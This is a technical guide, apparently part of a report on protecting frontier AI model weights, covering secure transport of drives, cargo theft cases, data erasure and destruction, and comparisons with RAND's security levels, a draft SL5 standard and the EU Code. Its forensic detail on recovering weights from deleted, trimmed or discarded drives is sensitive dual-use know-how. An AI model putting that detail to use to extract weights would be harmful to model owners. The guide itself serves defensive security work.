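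Police have recovered some of the equipment, but little from the largest thefts. In May, Southern California authorities announced that they had seized $4 million in cargo, including cooling equipment for data centres. In June, the California Highway Patrol recovered goods worth $2.2 million from three thefts, among them eight pallets of network switches made for Meta. Near Chicago, investigators found about $1 million of data-centre equipment and a trailer with $300,000 of copper wire. The thieves had changed the trailer's licence plate but missed a GPS tracker, which kept transmitting, according to Kundu in *Cargo thieves are now stealing millions in data center hardware*.

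These reports all describe stolen hardware, and none mentions stolen weights. Tom's Hardware's *Data center gear is being hijacked in transit* includes drives in a list of stolen goods. Most of the hardware in the reports was apparently new and on its way to be installed, so any drives in it were probably empty. The thefts are still relevant to weights because a used server with full drives looks much like a new one from outside the truck.

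### Preparing the drives

The first step is to encrypt the drives and try reading them without their keys before anyone packs them. If any weights are readable, the drive isn't ready to leave. Encryption has to start early because encrypting a full 30 TB hard disk can take nearly three days. A common failure is to put off encryption until the drives arrive because the truck is already booked. Writing the encrypted weights to new drives is safer than encrypting old ones, because a used flash drive may still contain unencrypted remnants.

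The owner should keep another copy of the weights until the shipped drives are safely installed. Before packing, someone should also record a hash of each drive's encrypted contents so that the recipient can detect any change.

Servers should travel without data if possible. Staff can remove the drives and either wipe them or ship them separately, and the owner can send the weights over the network once the server is running at its new site. This fails if staff leave a drive in the server. Many servers have a small flash drive on the main board that starts the operating system, and someone who empties only the front drive bays will miss it. Like any system disk, it may hold passwords or keys. Before closing the case, staff should compare the number of drives they removed with the number the server reports.

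A server that must travel with its drives should not be able to unlock them on the way. If it normally unlocks them without outside help, the owner should first make it depend on a key server as well, then withdraw its permission to use the key server before it leaves.

### Releasing the keys on arrival

The keys should travel by a different route from the drives, or not at all. With a key management system, nobody has to send the keys. The operator blocks them when the drives leave and unblocks them after the drives arrive. An isolated site can't contact such a system, so an employee might carry the key there on a smart card on another day, or two employees might each carry a share of it.

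Email is a poor second route for the passphrase. Verisk describes compromised business email as the main entry point for the second quarter's most sophisticated thefts, because it can give thieves shipment details, contact lists and the means to impersonate people the shipper trusts. An intruder in the shipping coordinator's mailbox would get the passphrase along with the delivery schedule if both were stored there.

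The other way this step fails is that someone releases the keys too early, on weak evidence that the drives have arrived. Several kinds of evidence that seem reasonable are easy to fake:

- A location signal, as the faked coordinates of the Texas load showed.
- A photograph from the driver. Keith Lewis of CargoNet told Truck News that he often sees AI-generated pictures of broken-down trucks, which thieves send to explain a delay.
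- A delivery confirmation from the address on the latest paperwork. Thieves can change the address after a legitimate carrier has collected the load, which gets past checks made only when choosing the carrier, as Verisk warns.

The sender should confirm delivery by phoning a named employee at the receiving site, using a number it had before the shipment began. The employee reads out the serial and seal numbers from the delivered items, and the sender checks them against a list that it did not send with the shipment. Even if they match, the decryption keys should stay blocked until the recipient has inspected the drives. If the shipment never arrives, the keys should stay blocked while the owner works out whether the weights are exposed.

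### Seals, numbers and custody records

Each case of drives needs a numbered, tamper-evident seal, and the packing list needs to include every drive's serial number. Counting drives matters because thieves may take only a few. According to testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), thieves who steal small amounts from a load avoid detection for much longer. A recipient who signs for "one case of drives" may not notice that it holds eleven drives instead of twelve.

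A broken seal or a wrong number is an obvious warning sign, but an intact seal is only moderate evidence that nobody opened the case. Roger Johnston's group at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years testing commercial seals and could defeat many within minutes using simple tools. A seal is also worthless if the recipient doesn't know what number to expect.

The outside of the case should not show what is in it. In September 2026, thieves took two trailers, one with Nvidia branding, from the self-driving truck company PlusAI in California. Rogelberg (2026), in *Thieves stole an Nvidia-branded truck filled with just 20,000 pounds of sand*, reports that they broke open the backs and abandoned both trailers, which held only sand for road tests. The logo may have attracted them, but this is uncertain because they also took the plain trailer.

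A custody record is a log of who held a drive, where and when, from installation to destruction. Each handover during a shipment needs an entry with the time, the place, the serial and seal numbers, and both people's names and signatures. The entry should also show how the person handing over the drives checked the recipient's identity. The man in Salt Lake City could presumably have signed for his load like any other driver, but a call to the carrier, on a number from an independent source, might have exposed him. One of Pachuca's clients has begun scanning driving licences to catch fake identities, although Tom's Hardware mentions AI-generated IDs as one reason false drivers get through.

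Gaps in the custody record are the main sign of failure. In July 2025 a truck carrying about $15 million of electronics reached a small carrier's lot in Reno, Nevada, after everyone had gone home. The lot had no fence or guard. HotHardware's *$15M Truckload Of Apple Products And AMD Chips Stolen In Brazen Heist* reports that thieves attached their own tractor to the trailer and drove it away, and that a manager noticed only the next morning. A custody record would have shown one person handing over the trailer and nobody receiving it. The shipper could have spotted the gap beforehand by asking who would sign for the load at that hour.

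The timing of a shipment can also create such gaps. CargoNet counted 252 thefts during Thanksgiving weeks over the past five years and blames short staffing for some of them. If a drive shipment planned for that week can be delayed, it should go out the following week.

Data lost in transit is hard to trace without a custody record. In 2007, the British tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, sent two discs with the personal details of 25 million people to the National Audit Office in London by courier, as unrecorded mail. The discs had a password but no encryption. They never arrived, and senior managers didn't hear about it for three weeks. With no record of any handover, nobody could say where the discs had gone missing, and the police never found them.

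### Inspecting the drives on receipt

The recipient should check the shipment before connecting anything to it, starting with the seals and then the serial number of every drive. A server needs a closer look because someone who had it overnight could have added a keylogger. Photographs of its interior taken before packing make any added part easier to notice.

The recipient connects the drives to a separate computer that doesn't have their keys and calculates a hash of the encrypted contents. If the hash differs from the one calculated before the move, the data has been damaged or tampered with, but a match doesn't rule out that someone copied the drive. The encrypted contents of a self-encrypting drive can't be read while it is locked, so the recipient has to unlock it on an isolated machine and check a digital signature on the weight files instead.

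This step usually fails because people rush. An installation team that is behind schedule plugs in the drives, gets the keys released, and mentions a torn seal a few days later. The recipient should report an unexplained delay the same way as a torn seal, even if everything looks intact, because someone may have used the time to copy the drives.

### How others move valuable data

Cloud companies have long lent customers rugged storage devices for moving data that would take too long to upload. Amazon's Snowball encrypts everything written to it, and Amazon's key service holds the keys, which are never stored permanently on the device. The customer unlocks it with an encrypted file and a 29-character code, both obtained online, so someone who steals the parcel gets neither. Amazon advises keeping the file and the code in separate places.

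Amazon has been phasing out its devices for physically moving data. In 2024 it withdrew the Snowmobile, a truck that carried up to 100,000 TB, and the Snowcone, a small device. It stopped offering Snowball to new customers in November 2025. These withdrawals suggest that faster networks now handle much of this data transfer. Amazon also runs sites where customers can upload data from their own drives, but customers have to protect the drives on the way there. Microsoft's Data Box and Google's Transfer Appliance were still available in 2025, but buyers should check the current terms and regions.

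Governments moving classified material rely more on people and packaging. US federal regulations require two opaque layers of wrapping that would show signs of tampering. Both layers carry the sender's and recipient's addresses, but only the inner one is marked with the classification. Top secret material may not go by ordinary mail. Couriers authorised to carry classified documents by hand must keep them under their control and can't leave them in a hotel room or a parked car overnight. Two employees on a direct trip could move a handful of drives with frontier weights under much the same rules at little cost, but a truckload of servers can't travel this way.

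The Transported Asset Protection Association (TAPA) publishes the freight industry's security standards. Its Facility Security Requirements cover warehouses, and its Trucking Security Requirements cover measures such as vehicle locks, tracking, driver training and planned stops. Each standard has three levels, and a shipper can require a particular level in its contract with the carrier. This is useful because, as Verisk points out, computing equipment worth several million dollars often travels as ordinary dry freight. But the standards are meant to prevent theft, and even the highest level does not require drives to be encrypted.

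### What protects the hardware and what protects the data

| Measure | Effect on the hardware | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tested encryption, with keys held back | None | Keeps it unreadable after a theft |
| Servers shipped without data | None | Leaves nothing to read |
| Escorts, checked carriers, guarded parking | Make theft harder | Help only if they prevent the theft |
| Trackers | May lead police to the load | None once someone has copied it |
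| Seals, serial numbers and custody records | Reveal missing items sooner | Show which drives a stranger may have held, and for how long |

An owner with a limited budget should fund the measures in the first two rows first. They require mostly staff time, and they work whether the thief rams an escort, forges the paperwork or steals a parcel from a doorstep. Escorts are worth paying for when the equipment itself is expensive. Overhaul puts the price of a leading AI server rack at about $3 million, which an insurer can reimburse. Freight companies tend to match their precautions to the value of the goods, so a single hard disk worth several hundred dollars will get little attention, even if the model on it cost hundreds of millions to train.

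## Erasing, returning and destroying drives

Drives also leave a data centre because they are old, broken or no longer needed. They go to a recycler or reseller, or back to the supplier, and a stranger may then be able to steal or buy one. What that person can read depends on how the owner erased the drive and whether it is a hard disk or a flash drive.

| What the owner did | What stays on a hard disk | What stays on a flash drive |
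|---|---|---|
| Deleted the files | All the data, until new files overwrite it | All the data, until the drive erases the cells |
| Ran a quick format | Almost all of it | Almost all of it at first, though it may read as zeros |
| Overwrote the whole drive once | Data in damaged sectors that the disk has stopped using | Data in spare cells |
| Used a degausser, which produces a very strong magnetic field | Nothing, if the field is strong enough for that disk | All of it |
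| Drilled a hole through it | Everything outside the hole | Everything on the chips the drill missed |

### Deleted files on a hard disk

A file system keeps an index of where each file's data is on the disk. Deleting a file marks its space as free in the index but leaves the data in place. Formatting can also leave most of the data in place, because it may do little more than replace the index. *Remembrance of Data Passed* (Garfinkel, 2004) reports that the Windows format command wrote to only 21,541 of the roughly 20 million sectors on a 10 GB disk, or 0.11%. Since Windows Vista, a full format has overwritten every sector, but a quick format still doesn't.

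Recovery programs can work without the index by file carving, which means searching the raw sectors for the recognisable beginning of a file and reading on from there. Weight files are easy to recover this way because a safetensors header lists the position of every tensor, and a large file written to a fairly empty disk is usually stored in long unbroken stretches.

Overwriting a disk once removes nearly all its data. Some can remain in sectors that the disk has retired as faulty, which ordinary commands can't reach. Overwriting a 30 TB disk takes about 33 hours.

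### Old copies on flash drives

A flash drive leaves old versions of a file behind because its controller writes data in small units called pages but can erase only whole blocks of many pages. The controller keeps a map of where the current version of each sector is. Later, in a process called garbage collection, it copies any pages still in use out of a block and then erases the block.

When someone deletes a file, most operating systems send the drive a TRIM command, which lists the sectors it no longer needs to keep. Many drives then immediately return zeros for those sectors, so an ordinary recovery program finds nothing. But the data can stay in the cells until garbage collection erases them, and garbage collection stops when the drive loses power. If someone pulls a drive from a server minutes after a deletion, a laboratory that bypasses the controller's map may still find the weights.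 Some USB adapters don't pass TRIM commands on to the drive, and Linux disk encryption blocks them by default.

Flash drives contain more memory than they advertise, to replace worn cells and make room for garbage collection. In 2011, Wei, Grupp and colleagues tested drives that had 6% to 25% extra (*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives*). In a 15 TB drive, that would be 0.9 to 3.75 TB. The smaller amount could hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per weight, and the larger could hold one at 16 bits. An ordinary overwrite can miss old data in this spare memory because it covers only the sectors the computer can address.

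Wei and colleagues measured how much data survives erasure. They filled drives with a recognisable pattern, tried to erase it, then took the drives apart and read the chips directly. Their equipment cost $1,000 to build, and they estimated that a simpler version would cost $200.

Eight of their 12 drives reported support for the standard erase command. One of the eight encrypted its data, so the researchers couldn't check the result. Four of the other seven erased everything reliably. Two more worked only after a recent firmware reset, and correctly reported an error when they failed. The last drive reported success although all its data was intact and its file system still opened.

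Overwriting the whole drive twice was usually enough to erase it, but one drive still had about 1 GB of old data after 20 passes. Programs meant to erase individual files did much worse, leaving between 4% and 75% of the contents on the internal flash drives. A researcher who runs such a program on a checkpoint and keeps using the drive can't assume that the checkpoint is gone. Degaussing had no effect on any of the seven chips tested.

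These drives are now about 15 years old. Chips from newer drives are harder to interpret because their controllers scramble data more thoroughly and often encrypt it. But commercial recovery tools can put some controllers into a maintenance mode and read old pages through the drive's firmware, without removing a chip.

### Studies of second-hand drives

Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, then graduate students at MIT, bought 158 used hard disks and published their results in 2003. Of the 129 that worked, only 12 had been properly erased, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*. The previous owners of 28 had made little or no attempt to erase anything. MIT News reported that roughly 60% had been reformatted, but CBS News put the number at 51 of the 129. One formatted disk still held more than 5,000 credit card numbers. Garfinkel later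 expanded the collection to 235 disks. He did not read the 59 that didn't work, although a laboratory could probably have repaired some of them.

Later results vary widely. The erasure company Blancco recovered personal or confidential data from 78% of 200 used drives in 2016, according to Fortune's *People Leave a Scary Amount of Data on Hard Drives* (2016). A second Blancco study found personal data on 15% of 159 drives bought in 2018, as Resource Recycling (2019) reported. The security company Kaspersky found that 11% of 185 used devices were clean and that file carving could recover data from 74%, according to ITPro's *90% of second-hand storage contains personal and business data*. A student at Abertay University in Scotland bought 100 used USB sticks and flash drives, 98 of which looked empty. TechRadar's *Here's why you should never sell used USB drives or SSDs* reports that 32 were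 properly wiped and that he recovered some files from 26 and every file from the other 42.

Blancco and Kaspersky have a commercial interest in alarming results, and the studies define leftover data differently. They sampled drives sold on the open market, so their percentages are weak evidence about drives from data centres. But they show that a drive that looks empty often still holds readable data.

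Few buyers of used drives look for leftover data. In a 2024 Swiss survey, *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices*, many buyers hadn't inspected the contents of the devices they bought, and none had used forensic techniques. A buyer who used a file-carving program might still miss model weights, because these programs mostly search for photographs, documents and other common files. A buyer who knew that the drive came from an AI company would only have to add a pattern that matches weight files to the search.

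### Reading an overwritten hard disk

In 1996 the computer scientist Peter Gutmann argued that a laboratory might recover overwritten data from a hard disk. A disk's write head doesn't follow exactly the same path each time, so a thin strip of the old data can survive at the edge of a track. A 1 written over a 0 also produces a slightly weaker signal than a 1 written over another 1. Gutmann proposed overwriting disks 35 times, with patterns designed for all the recording methods then in use. Many erasure programs adopted all 35 passes, although no single disk needed more than a few of the patterns. In a later note, which Garfinkel quotes, Gutmann called the full procedure "pointless".

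Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar tested the idea in 2008 by examining overwritten disks with a magnetic force microscope. On a disk that had seen normal use, they could identify an old bit correctly 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If the errors are independent, the chance of recovering all 16 bits of a weight is

0.56^16 ≈ 0.00009

or about one in 11,000. Their best result was 92% per bit, on an older disk that had held nothing else before the overwrite. At that rate, 0.92^16 ≈ 26% of the weights would come back intact. But the thief would need to know where each bit had been, and these microscopes are extremely slow. A 2 TB model has 1.6 × 10^13 bits. Even at a million bits a second, far faster than any such microscope works, reading them would take six months.

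Tracks have become much narrower since 2008, which leaves less old data at their edges. Microscopes have improved too, but no published work shows that this makes up for the narrower tracks. Wei and colleagues, who had worked closely with several government agencies, knew of no public demonstration of anyone recovering data in bulk from an overwritten hard disk, though they noted that there might have been a secret one. Garfinkel likewise thought that secret agencies might manage it but that nobody else could. One full overwrite therefore seems enough for a working hard disk unless the owner is worried about the most capable states. Such an owner can destroy the disk after overwriting it.

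### The disk from the shuttle Columbia

Physically damaging a drive is a less reliable way to destroy its data than overwriting it. When the space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, a hard disk with results from a physics experiment fell in Texas. Searchers found it about six months later in a dry lake bed. The case had partly melted, its seal had failed and dirt had got in. Technicians at the recovery company Kroll Ontrack cleaned the platters, mounted them in another drive of the same type and recovered about 99% of the data.

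The technicians who worked on Columbia's disk were lucky that its platters were pitted and scratched but not warped, and that it was only about half full, with most of the damage in the empty part. A laboratory today can still move platters to a donor drive, but a modern disk stores thousands of times more data on the same area, so a similar scratch would destroy much more. Many disks also keep calibration data on their circuit boards, which the laboratory would have to recover first. Deliberate damage is often milder than the damage to Columbia's disk. For example, a hole 10 mm wide removes about 1.3% of a platter's recording surface, which is about 6,000 square millimetres on each side.

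Kroll Ontrack recovered nothing from two other disks on the shuttle, but this shows only that its methods failed on those disks at that time. Another laboratory might have had better replacement parts, an unpublished technique or more money. In its study of used disks, Secure Data Recovery counted a disk as sanitised if it found no recoverable data, according to Ubergizmo (2023). That rule is reasonable for a survey, but the owner of a frontier model needs stronger evidence that the data is gone, such as proof that every copy of the key has been destroyed.

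### Clear, purge and destroy

The most widely used guide to erasing drives is NIST's Special Publication 800-88, which the agency revised in September 2025. Unlike the previous edition, NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025) mostly leaves the commands for particular drives to other standards and concentrates on how an organisation should run its sanitisation programme. In the July draft, which has the same title, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) define three methods:

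- **Clear** means overwriting or resetting every part of the drive that the user can address. It protects against someone who reads the drive through its normal connection.
- **Purge** means making recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, while leaving the drive potentially usable. It includes built-in sanitise commands and cryptographic erase.
- **Destroy** gives the same protection as purge, but nobody can store data on the drive again.

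The choice between clearing, purging and destroying a drive depends on how sensitive the data is, whether the owner wants to reuse the drive and whether it will leave the owner's control. Chandramouli and Hibbard allow an owner to clear a drive that holds moderately confidential data and accept that a skilled person might recover some of it. They warn that clearing may not reach all the old data on flash, and they advise against overwriting any drive more than once because extra passes add very little protection. For weights, purging is the sensible minimum even when the drive will stay in the building, since it usually takes less time than a full overwrite. If a drive no longer responds to commands, the owner has to destroy it unless sound encryption already protects the data.

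After sanitising a drive, somebody has to verify and validate the result. Verification means checking that the procedure finished without errors, and validation means deciding whether it was good enough for this drive and this data. A degausser might complete its cycle on a flash drive without errors, which would pass verification but should fail validation. Connolly's *NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, published by Blancco, describes the same distinction in the final version of the NIST guidelines.

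Chandramouli and Hibbard consider it unnecessary to read samples from an erased drive unless the organisation requires it. An owner of frontier weights probably should require it, because one of the drives Wei tested reported success but erased nothing. Reading a few thousand random sectors takes minutes and would have exposed that failure. Sampling would not find data left in spare cells, so it can't replace a sound erasure method.

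The last step is to issue a certificate for each drive that records its serial number, the method and tool used, the result, the person responsible and the drive's destination. Drives that nobody sanitised won't have a certificate, so the owner has to find them by comparing the certificates with the list of drives and the custody records.

### When cryptographic erase works

Cryptographic erase leaves the encrypted weights on the drive and destroys the key. It takes less than a second on many self-encrypting drives, however large they are, and it covers spare cells and retired sectors as long as the data in them is encrypted. It is valid only under these conditions:

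1. No unencrypted weights were on the drive before encryption began, unless the owner sanitised it in between. Chandramouli and Hibbard also rule out cryptographic erase if nobody knows whether this is true.
2. No usable copy of the key survives anywhere.
3. If the drive itself stores the key, the owner can sanitise the place where it is stored. If the drive stores only a wrapped key, destroying every copy of the wrapping key is enough.
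4. The cipher, the keys and the wrapping are strong, and the keys are truly random.

The first condition often fails on drives that were in use before their owner adopted encryption, because any unencrypted data left on them stays readable after the key is destroyed. The owner can use the dates in the list of drives to check whether the condition holds.

The second condition requires searching for copies of the data key, which may still be in a server's memory, in a backup of the drive's header or in an escrow safe. If the owner split the key into five shares, any three of which can rebuild it, the owner has to destroy at least three of them. If a cloud key service delays deletion, the drive isn't erased until the waiting period ends, because someone could still cancel the deletion.

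The third condition is a problem for software encryption on flash. Overwriting the LUKS header of a flash drive may leave the old header, with its wrapped key, in a spare cell. If a passphrase protects that key, a laboratory that recovers the header can try to guess the passphrase.

With a self-encrypting drive, the owner has to trust that the maker's erase command works. Wei and colleagues thought it "unduly optimistic" to assume that all makers would erase the stored keys correctly, given the faults they had found in other erase commands. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest that makers publish how their drives handle keys and errors. In their fictional example, a drive that finds a defect where a key is stored tries to rewrite that location, and can then report success. A buyer should ask what happens if that attempt fails. Combining cryptographic erase with a block erase, which resets the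 flash cells, gives some protection if either command is faulty.

### Destruction and particle sizes

IEEE 2883, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out sanitisation techniques for particular types of drive and connection. NIST now refers readers to it for these details. For a working flash drive, the techniques include commands that erase every block, even spare ones.

IEEE 2883 no longer accepts shredding as destruction, according to the vendor Returna's *IEEE 2883 vs NIST 800-88*. Chandramouli and Hibbard would allow shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, which leaves melting, incineration and disintegration as the stronger options. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, indicates that the final NIST guide kept their warning about shredding and pulverising.

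The NSA's 2020 manual on destroying storage devices, which covers classified data, requires flash drives to be reduced to particles with edges of 2 mm or less. For hard disks, it allows either disintegration to the same size or degaussing with an approved machine followed by physical damage to the platters. The degausser has to match the disk, since some of the largest current disks use materials that are harder to demagnetise. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that existing machines may be too weak for these disks.

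The reason for such a small size is how densely disks store data. Suppose a 30 TB disk has ten platters, so that each side holds 1.5 TB on about 6,000 square millimetres. A square piece with 2 mm edges then contains

1.5 TB ÷ 6,000 × 4 = 1 GB

on each side, or 500 million 16-bit weights. A piece 20 mm across, from a coarser shredder, contains 100 GB. Nobody has publicly recovered a model from such pieces. A laboratory would have to image them under a microscope and work out how they fit together, which becomes harder still when they are mixed with the remains of other drives. Flash chips can be even denser, although breaking one usually destroys the wiring needed to read it. If the data was properly encrypted and the key is gone, the size of the pieces doesn't matter.

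### Morgan Stanley

In 2016 the American bank Morgan Stanley closed two data centres used by its wealth management business. It hired a moving and storage company with no experience in destroying data to dispose of thousands of drives and servers. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the mover sold some of the equipment to another company, which resold it through an online auction site with customers' data still on it.

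Morgan Stanley learned in 2017 that some of its drives had been sold with readable data on them, when an IT consultant in Oklahoma emailed to say he had bought them. The bank bought those drives back, but according to the SEC it never recovered the vast majority of the devices. The ones it recovered contained thousands of pieces of unencrypted customer data.

A second failure involved servers in local branches. While replacing them, Morgan Stanley found that 42 were missing. They had come with encryption software, but the bank had not turned it on for years. The bank also told customers in 2020 that a software flaw could have left small amounts of deleted data on the disks unencrypted. Cryptographic erase could not have protected this data, because destroying the keys only makes encrypted data unreadable.

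| Year | Who received the money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator | $60 million |
| 2022 | Customers, through a class-action settlement | $60 million |
| 2022 | SEC | $35 million |
| 2023 | Six US states | $6.5 million |

The total was $161.5 million. The SEC said the failures affected the personal data of about 15 million customers. Morgan Stanley settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings.

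Garfinkel described a smaller version of the same failure in 2004. One of his second-hand disks came from a Chicago bank's cash machine and held a year of transactions, with more than 3,000 card numbers. The bank had hired a contractor, which had hired a subcontractor. The bank and the contractor both assumed that someone would erase the disks, but the contract didn't specify how. An owner of model weights can avoid relying on such a chain by sanitising the drives before a contractor collects them.

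### A failed drive under warranty

Suppose a 30 TB hard disk that held weights fails and the server no longer detects it, so the owner can't overwrite it or send it an erase command. The supplier has already sent a replacement and will charge $800 unless the owner returns the old disk within 30 days.

A supplier that receives a failed disk under warranty may be able to read it. Many failures affect only the circuit board or the heads, and replacing those parts can make the disk work again. The supplier might do this to diagnose the fault or resell the disk. Chandramouli and Hibbard consider a drive exchanged under warranty to be outside the owner's control, but not one sent for maintenance under a contract that protects the data.

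| What the list of drives shows | What to do with the failed disk |
|---|---|
| Software encrypted everything from the start, and only a key management system holds the wrapping key | Destroy every key copy, then return it |
| Only the disk's own encryption protects the weights | Keep and destroy it, unless there is strong evidence that the firmware is sound |
| Weights arrived before encryption began | Keep and destroy it |
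| Nobody knows when encryption began or where the keys are | Keep and destroy it |

If the list shows that encryption began on 3 March and the first checkpoint arrived on 10 March, the disk is in the first row. The operator confirms that the wrapping key is used only for this disk, or moves the other disks to a new key. Two people then approve the deletion of the wrapping key, including any copy in backups or escrow, and remove any copy of the data key from the server's memory. Once any deletion delay has passed, the operator can return the disk.

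If a checkpoint was written to the disk before encryption was turned on, the owner should keep the disk. Parts of that checkpoint may survive unencrypted in retired sectors, and a disk that is about to fail may have many of them. The owner could degauss the disk before returning it, but the supplier may refuse a disk it can no longer test, and the degausser may not be strong enough.

Keeping failed disks is cheap compared with the value of the weights. If 1.5% of 10,000 disks fail in a year and the supplier charges $800 for each, keeping all 150 costs $120,000, or about 0.15% of the $78 million that RAND cites as the cost of training GPT-4. Some suppliers sell a contract option that lets customers keep failed drives, and it is best to ask for it before buying the hardware.

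Garfinkel advised either never sending hard disks back for service or never writing unencrypted data to them. He also imagined a disk altered to appear faulty so that its owner would return it, full of data, to whoever tampered with it. Encrypting data before it reaches the disk would defeat this attack too.

Failed disks need to be kept in a locked container and logged in the custody record until they are destroyed. A box of failed disks waiting for collection can hold more of a model than any one server, and nobody will notice immediately if a disk is missing.

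## Checking the arrangements against published standards

Comparing the arrangements for stored weights with a published standard can reveal overlooked measures, and some laws now require developers to follow published rules. But a developer can follow the wording of several of these rules and still have a model stolen in readable form, because the rules deal mostly with whether the weights are encrypted, and seldom with what a thief gets by taking the whole server.

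RAND's five security levels are still the most detailed description of weight protection, although RAND says they are not meant as a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a later draft standard for the highest level. The EU has a code of practice for the most advanced models, and California and New York have passed laws on them. Older rules cover other valuable data. NIST's SP 800-171 protects sensitive government information that contractors hold, PCI DSS protects payment card numbers, and an NSA scheme covers classified data on commercial products. FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for encryption products.

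| Rules | Encryption | Keys | Copies | Premises | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | At least 128-bit, "best effort" | No rule on where to keep them | Mostly in cloud data centres | The cloud provider's guards | The developer, yearly |
| SL2 | At least 256-bit | In a key management system | On servers only | Authorised people only | An accredited outside firm |
| SL3 | As SL2 | On dedicated machines | In a few central places | Two locked doors or checkpoints | Skilled outside attackers with inside access |
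| SL4 | Also during use, where available | Inside the processor's protected area | In physically separate setups | No phones, laptops or USB sticks nearby | Teams that try to get the weights out |
| SL5 | As SL4 | No recovery if lost | On an isolated network or in HSM-like devices | Armed guards, and nobody works alone | As SL4, plus a team searching for unknown flaws |
| Draft by Thiergart and colleagues | Encrypted media between sites | In hardware on each AI chip | In isolated enclaves, each at one site | Built to US intelligence rules | The developer's own security chief |
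| EU Code | At least 256-bit | On a TPM | In a register of devices and locations | Required staff only, with inspections | The EU's AI Office, using the developer's reports |
| California and New York laws | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer decides | The developer decides | State authorities |
| SP 800-171 | In storage and in transit (2024 edition) | The owner's own key rules | Controls on media and backups | Authorised people only | Outside assessors for many defence contractors |
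| PCI DSS | Card numbers unreadable wherever stored | Wrapping key apart from the data key | Yearly inventory of media | Controlled entry | Outside assessors for large merchants |
| NSA scheme | Two independent layers | Separate credentials for each layer | On approved products | Government rules for classified data | The NSA |
| FIPS 140-3 | Approved methods, such as AES | Protected inside the product | Not covered | Not covered | An accredited laboratory |

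### RAND's levels and stolen drives

Each of RAND's levels includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1, which should stop amateurs, doesn't rule out storing the key with the encrypted weights, and it allows some copies outside data centres. An encrypted laptop with its key in an ordinary file could therefore meet SL1's storage rules.

SL2 adds the most protection for weights on a stolen drive. Its important changes are that a key management system holds the keys and releases them only after authentication, and that weights may no longer be stored on laptops. The longer key matters little in practice. SL2 also requires a way for employees to report a lost device easily and without blame, so that the security team can deactivate it remotely. This saves time, but deactivation has no effect on a drive that a thief has removed and connected to another computer.

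At SL3, machines that hold weights or keys do no other work, and no other organisation shares them. RAND suggests allowing no more than 20 people to copy the weights. Each new copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive, and this is a good time to add the new drive to the list.

Much of what SL4 adds concerns networks. For example, it limits the data leaving the protected setup each year to around 5% of the size of the weights, or 100 GB for a 2 TB model. Someone who walks out with a 15 TB drive bypasses this limit. The ban on devices near the setup helps more, as does guarding that prevents any one or two people from entering without further approval.

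RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. Guards, doors and cameras no longer protect a drive once it is stolen, so the owner should count only the layers that remain, often just the encryption.

Under SL5, an ordinary drive would very rarely be stolen outside the building. Any storage device that carries information out of the isolated network may hold at most about a hundredth of the model, or 20 GB for 2 TB of weights. The weights themselves may leave only inside an HSM-like device, and in 2024 RAND knew of no such device. SL5 also specifies an enclosure that meets "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", which must be a mistake, because that standard has only four levels.

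RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, has since proposed a national programme to get there. Nevo also warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers with few resources. If so, a level designed to stop a lone professional may stop fewer of these attackers over time.

No organisation certifies that a developer has reached a given level. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were much further behind. The estimate was a personal impression, because the companies don't publish this information. SL2 prohibits keeping copies of the weights on researchers' laptops, but some companies still did so then. A developer can evidently have most of a level's measures and still lack one that matters a great deal in a burglary.

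### The draft standard for SL5

The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Under the draft, developers would keep the most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", which are isolated networks, each at a single site. Connections out of an enclave are deliberately too slow to carry the weights, and no network may link two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the slow connection has to travel on encrypted physical media.

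Moving weights by drive goes against the usual advice to send them over a network, and against RAND's rule that a drive large enough for the model should never leave the site. It prevents an intruder on the network from sending the weights out, but it puts more drives in transit. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of training at several sites that exchange updates by drive every day. Two sites that each sent one drive a day would make 730 shipments a year. The draft lists moving weights by drive as an open question, partly because it might make training across several sites impractical.

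The draft is more specific about network equipment than about these drives. It requires traffic between sites to pass through two encryption devices from different makers, each validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3. For the drives, it specifies encryption and "appropriate physical safeguards". The draft is written as an addition to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. It has no section on media protection, although it states that developers will also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards. An owner could reasonably apply the two-maker rule to the drives as well.

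Inside an enclave, each AI accelerator keeps its keys in a secure component that the rest of the server can't read. The weights arrive encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts them. A thief who took every drive in the server, including the system disk, would have no key. Someone who took the whole server would also have the accelerator, so the draft requires the accelerator to resist tampering. Current accelerators don't meet this requirement. Thiergart and colleagues note that accelerator makers' threat models exclude physical attacks, and that new hardware security features take years to develop.

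The draft also lacks an outside inspector. The US government accredits rooms that hold its most sensitive intelligence, but under the draft the developer's chief security officer or site security manager would accredit the developer's own rooms.

### The EU Code and the state laws

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses this risk. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show they comply. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the people who led the drafting say they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties.

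For unreleased models, the Code requires a secure internal register of all devices and locations that hold weights, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. It also requires measures to prevent copying to unmanaged devices, protection during storage and transport, and regular inspections of the premises for unauthorised people and devices. An appendix specifies encryption of at least 256 bits, with the keys on a TPM, and decryption only into memory that doesn't keep its contents.

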